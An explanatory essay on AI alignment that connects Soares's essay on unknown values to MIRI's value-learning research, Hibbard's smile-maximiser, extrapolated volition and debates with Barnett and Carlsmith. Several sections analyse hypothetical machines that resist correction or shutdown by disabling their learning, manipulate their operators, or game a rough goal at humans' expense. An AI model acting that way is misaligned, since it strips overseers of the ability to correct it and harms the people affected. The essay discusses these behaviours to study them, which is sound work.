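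Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that later may be too late, because certain values or distributions of power could become effectively permanent within the lifetimes of people alive today. Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe includes such an outcome if it destroys most of humanity's potential, but leaves out smaller permanent losses. MacAskill agrees with Soares that nobody can describe the best future, and thinks committing to one now would be a great mistake. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a society with very little existential risk, where many futures remain possible, many moral views can flourish, and people make major decisions thoughtfully.

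## What has the essay to do with giving an AI the right goals?

When Soares wrote "You don't get to know what you're fighting for", his job was to study how people could give a machine good goals. The essay never mentions AI, and readers can judge its argument without any view on the subject, but it shares ideas and wording with that work.

In January 2015, four months before the essay, *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) completed a set of six papers that explain MIRI's research agenda, according to the institute's *New report*. In the paper, Soares asked how a machine could act as its operators intend when they have "poor introspective access to their own goals". In the essay, he likewise says that humans in general can't yet look inside themselves well enough to know all they care about.

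The essay's phrase "thousand shards of desire" is also connected to MIRI, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, who coined it, co-founded the institute. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks why natural selection, which favours only reproduction, produced people who invent condoms. He answers that early brains could not work out that eating fat in autumn would help them have young the next summer, so selection favoured brains that simply liked fat. When later brains became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already liked, whether or not it still led to children.

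Soares uses this story in the essay to explain why human values are complicated, and in the paper to show that understanding a purpose does not make anyone adopt it. People who learn what sex evolved for do not conclude that contraception is wrong. A clever machine could likewise work out what its makers intended and still do something else. Soares never draws this comparison in the essay, so what follows is an interpretation that draws on his other work.

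### Why a rough goal can go badly wrong

A person with only a rough idea of their values can still do a lot of good. But Soares thinks a very capable machine with a rough goal could do enormous harm, because it would search far more widely than a person would for ways to achieve that goal. If it were asked to cure cancer, it might kidnap people to experiment on, since nothing in the goal rules that out.

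Soares's main example is a proposal that the computer scientist Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later admitted was flawed. Hibbard suggested training a simple program to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then building an intelligent machine to bring about as much of that happiness as possible. Soares describes the range of possible results by how many human-shaped objects appear happy, how big they are on average, and how much they matter morally. Nearly everything people have experienced lies in a small part of this range, where the objects are about two metres tall and are people.

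Hibbard's goal depends only on the number of smiles, so the machine can score higher by making smaller objects, which take less material. The material in one 70-kilogram person would make 70,000 one-gram figures, which would score 70,000 times as high as the person if the recogniser accepted them. The smallest things that can imitate a smile matter very little morally, so the machine ends up with a huge score and almost nothing of value. Soares compares this to a theorem about linear programming, a method for finding the best option within fixed limits. Under the theorem, the best score always occurs at a corner of the range of options. If a goal leaves out something people care about, the machine has no reason to keep that thing away from an extreme.

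Adding rules one at a time doesn't remove the problem, because each rule blocks one route and the machine still searches for the highest number. If the operators insist on real humans, the machine may drug people. If the operators then forbid drugs, it may stimulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

Soares builds on Yudkowsky's claim that human values are complex and fragile. They are complex if no simple principle generates them all, and fragile if getting one part wrong, such as giving too little weight to freedom, could destroy nearly all the value of the result. In the essay, Soares argues only for complexity. His practical advice would make little sense if every rough goal led to disaster. He can give that advice and still believe values are fragile only because people have limited power and keep adjusting what they do.

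The fragility claim also has less support. Soares says defending it is beyond the scope of his paper. Yudkowsky has illustrated it with a future in which nobody feels boredom and people replay one perfect experience forever. The researcher Katja Grace points out that examples like this are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. Removing boredom is a large change, and a goal that gave boredom a little too much weight might do far less damage.

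### Learning values instead of writing them down

If people can't state their values, they can't write them into a computer program. Soares replies that programmers can't write an exact rule for recognising cats either, but they can train a program to do so from labelled pictures. A machine might learn to rate outcomes in a similar way.

A machine can learn the wrong lesson from examples. Soares retells an old and possibly invented story about a program that learned to spot tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the program had learned to detect brightness. Someone who labels happy people as good and suffering people as bad might likewise forget to include an example of a mechanical figure that only looks happy. The machine could ask about such gaps, but it would need to know which ones matter. Soares imagines a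 machine that spends one week asking about wind and another week asking about altitude, then asks whether brains are necessary long after its programmers have lost interest.

A machine's model of the world may also change after it has learned its goal. Suppose programmers train it to make diamond, which they define by how carbon atoms are bonded. If it then adopts a theory whose basic parts are protons, neutrons and electrons, nothing in the theory may count as a carbon atom, and the machine would have no reason to prefer one outcome to another. The essay's ex-believer faces a similar loss but still wants humanity to flourish, and nobody knew how to make a machine recover its goal as reliably.

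Another approach is for the machine to build a model of its operators and work out what they want. Soares warns that this could reward the machine for changing its operators so that their wishes are easier to satisfy. The example of the friend at the white wall shows the same problem on a small scale, since a machine scored on the number of wishes it satisfied would score higher by handing out the sandwiches.

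### Why a machine may not allow correction

Soares tells readers to expect their goals to shift. This advice is safe for most people because they act slowly, other people can stop them, and they usually accept that they might be wrong. A powerful machine may have none of these safeguards.

Suppose a machine rates smiling figures highly and predicts that further training will lower that rating. It expects to build a million figures if training stops now and a thousand if training continues. Stopping is a thousand times better by its present ratings, so it has a reason to disable the part of itself that learns, even if it neither dislikes nor misunderstands its programmers.

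Making the machine unsure of its goal does not guarantee that it will accept correction. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that a machine that learns values by observing people could still resist changes to its method of learning, even if that method were faulty. They wanted machines that would accept these changes too, but said that nobody had yet formally defined this property. One small test case was to design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a button, but has no incentive to press the button itself or to keep others from pressing it.

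This contrast depends on picturing the machine as something that rates possible futures and picks the action leading to the best one. It is also partly a contrast between weak and strong agents. An unchecked dictator with a simple theory of the good would be dangerous for some of the same reasons.

### Asking what people would want after reflection

If people don't know what they want, a machine built to do what they want has no clear instructions. One response is extrapolated volition, which means finding out what a person or group would want if they knew more and thought longer. This would suit Soares's essay well, because he expects that people's present goals won't survive close examination.

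But Soares points out that a machine would have to predict which moral arguments would change people's minds, and that a powerful search for persuasive arguments may find bad ones, including some that cause religious conversions or psychotic breakdowns, after which people sincerely approve of their new views. Programmers would have to define validity in ethics before they could tell the machine to use only valid arguments. The machine couldn't just ask people which arguments are valid, because they would also approve of an invalid argument that was extremely persuasive.

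In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Soares (2022) moves from how a machine might do this to who should decide. He expects that a small group may one day have to use powerful AI to prevent a catastrophe. He argues that such a group should make the world safe and then hand the larger decisions to a process that leaves room for moral progress, rather than impose its own morals or even those of everyone alive today. He asks readers to imagine that the ancient Romans had been able to lock in their moral views forever. His argument is close to Bostrom's case for keeping options open. It also follows naturally from the essay, since people who don't know exactly what they are fighting for shouldn't make their current guess permanent.

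One commenter on the post objected that there is no neutral procedure for developing values. People who reflect from different starting points may reach different conclusions, and choosing how to combine their wishes already requires a view about what is good. The commenter didn't think this was a disaster, but wanted Soares to admit that any procedure would reflect its designers' values.

Another commenter replied that Soares meant a procedure that does not favour the operators' present values over those of other people or later generations, not one free of human values. This commenter expected thoughtful people to agree on serious matters such as slavery. On lesser matters, they could live differently, since the universe has plenty of room. It was an open question how many arbitrary choices would remain.

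The same commenter saw nothing false in Soares's claim that if the group does its job properly, it shouldn't matter who is in it. That claim is harder to accept than his main advice. Soares guesses that extrapolating his own wishes would lead to nearly the same future as extrapolating humanity's, because he cares about fairness and would let humanity choose. But in "Caring about something larger than yourself", he accepts that someone else might reflect and give up fairness. A future built on that person's wishes could be very different. The problem is worse if reflection partly creates values, because then the order in which people hear the arguments may help determine which values they end up with.

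In a series of essays on AI and control over the future, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that even a process including everyone alive would leave out nearly everyone it affected. Extrapolated volition, he writes, "merely re-allocates influence" to the preferences of the present generation.

### Do language models already know what people value?

Soares wrote his paper before large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that these models should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. He separated two tasks: building something that can judge outcomes about as well as an ordinary person, and making a machine pursue the outcomes judged good. Barnett said MIRI had presented both as hard, and that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had nearly achieved the first. It gave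 sensible answers to moral questions and usually did what people meant.

As evidence of MIRI's earlier view, Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Soares used a scene from the film *Fantasia*. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this fairly realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect near-future models to fail that way.

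Yudkowsky replied in the discussion under Barnett's post that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting what people would approve of, and that the hard part was making it care. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because it increases how much someone has to get into the machine's preferences, and that predicting those values well does not put them there. Barnett protested that he had never accused MIRI of thinking machines would fail to understand people, and that he had said so in the post.

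The 2015 paper supports each side on a different point. Soares wrote in its introduction that a system smart enough to work out what people intended "is not compelled to act accordingly", so MIRI did not invent the distinction between understanding and caring after language models appeared. But the paper also treats a machine's possible ignorance of which gaps in its examples matter as a serious problem, and a modern language model can easily tell that brains matter more than wind. Soares had suggested that a good enough model of humans might contain such answers. Language models made that suggestion practical, which is progress on part of the problem he described.

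Soares's reply to Barnett comes closest to the essay. He said the hard part was identifying a goal that would still be good if a superintelligent machine pursued it with all its power, not working out whom to call when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre. He doubted that ordinary people could identify such a goal directly, so a model that answers moral questions as well as they do wouldn't have done it either. He said the task would not be especially hard if people could rely on an indirect method such as extrapolated volition. He considered choosing a good goal less than a fifth of the whole problem, and thought most of the difficulty lay in getting an AI to pursue any chosen goal.

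Barnett can answer with the practical half of the essay, where Soares says people don't need an exact account of their values to see that extinction is bad. A machine may not need one either. Yudkowsky himself had written that by successful alignment he meant an AI that doesn't kill everyone, which is far short of one with perfect values. This is a good reply to anyone who demands a complete theory of value before building anything. But it doesn't show that a machine will act on its common sense once it is powerful enough to ignore people, and that is now the main disagreement.

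### Predicting values that people have never shown

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher de Font-Reaulx (2025) gives a reason why the task may be easier than Soares suggests. People care about many things that their behaviour has never revealed, but some of these can still be predicted. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but he is confident that the cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens health, which nearly everyone values.

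He proposes that a machine could make the same kind of inference. In his model, an outcome's value is what it is worth for its own sake plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about. Suppose someone rates having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut their risk from 15% to 5%. Their expected score is −15 without the vaccination and −5 with it, so being vaccinated is worth 10 points to them, even if they have never thought about vaccines.

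De Font-Reaulx concludes that human values are not irreducibly complex. His argument works well for things people want as a means to something else, and it helps explain why nearly everyone can predict that others would oppose an unfamiliar catastrophe. But the calculation has to start from a list of what the person values for its own sake, and the essay's hardest questions are about that list. We can't tell from someone's fear of flu whether they think a second copy of a mind matters, or whether they would press the button to restore their old friend.

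He also leaves open what a machine should do when a person's wish is based on a mistaken belief. For example, someone may want to smoke only because they believe it is harmless. The machine could help them smoke, or act on what they would want if they knew the truth. The second option is a small case of extrapolated volition, so it again raises some of the difficulties Soares described.

### What training makes a model care about

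Soares and Yudkowsky have not become more hopeful. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it (Hiscott, 2025, *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*). Shortly before the book was published, the Clearer Thinking podcast's interviewer asked Soares why helpful chatbots shouldn't give people hope. He answered with the book's analogy to human evolution.

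This repeats the story from "Thou Art Godshatter" as a warning that training may give an AI tangled values of its own. Training that rewards helpful behaviour may produce a system with strange motives that happened to earn rewards, and those motives could have terrible results once the system has more power.

In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but finds it less alarming than they do. One important flaw in the analogy with evolution is that ancestral brains had no concept of reproductive fitness that selection could have turned into a goal. Language models learn from human writing before companies train them to be helpful, so they may already have human-like ideas of honesty and kindness that training can build on. Whether training does build on them is partly a question for experiments.
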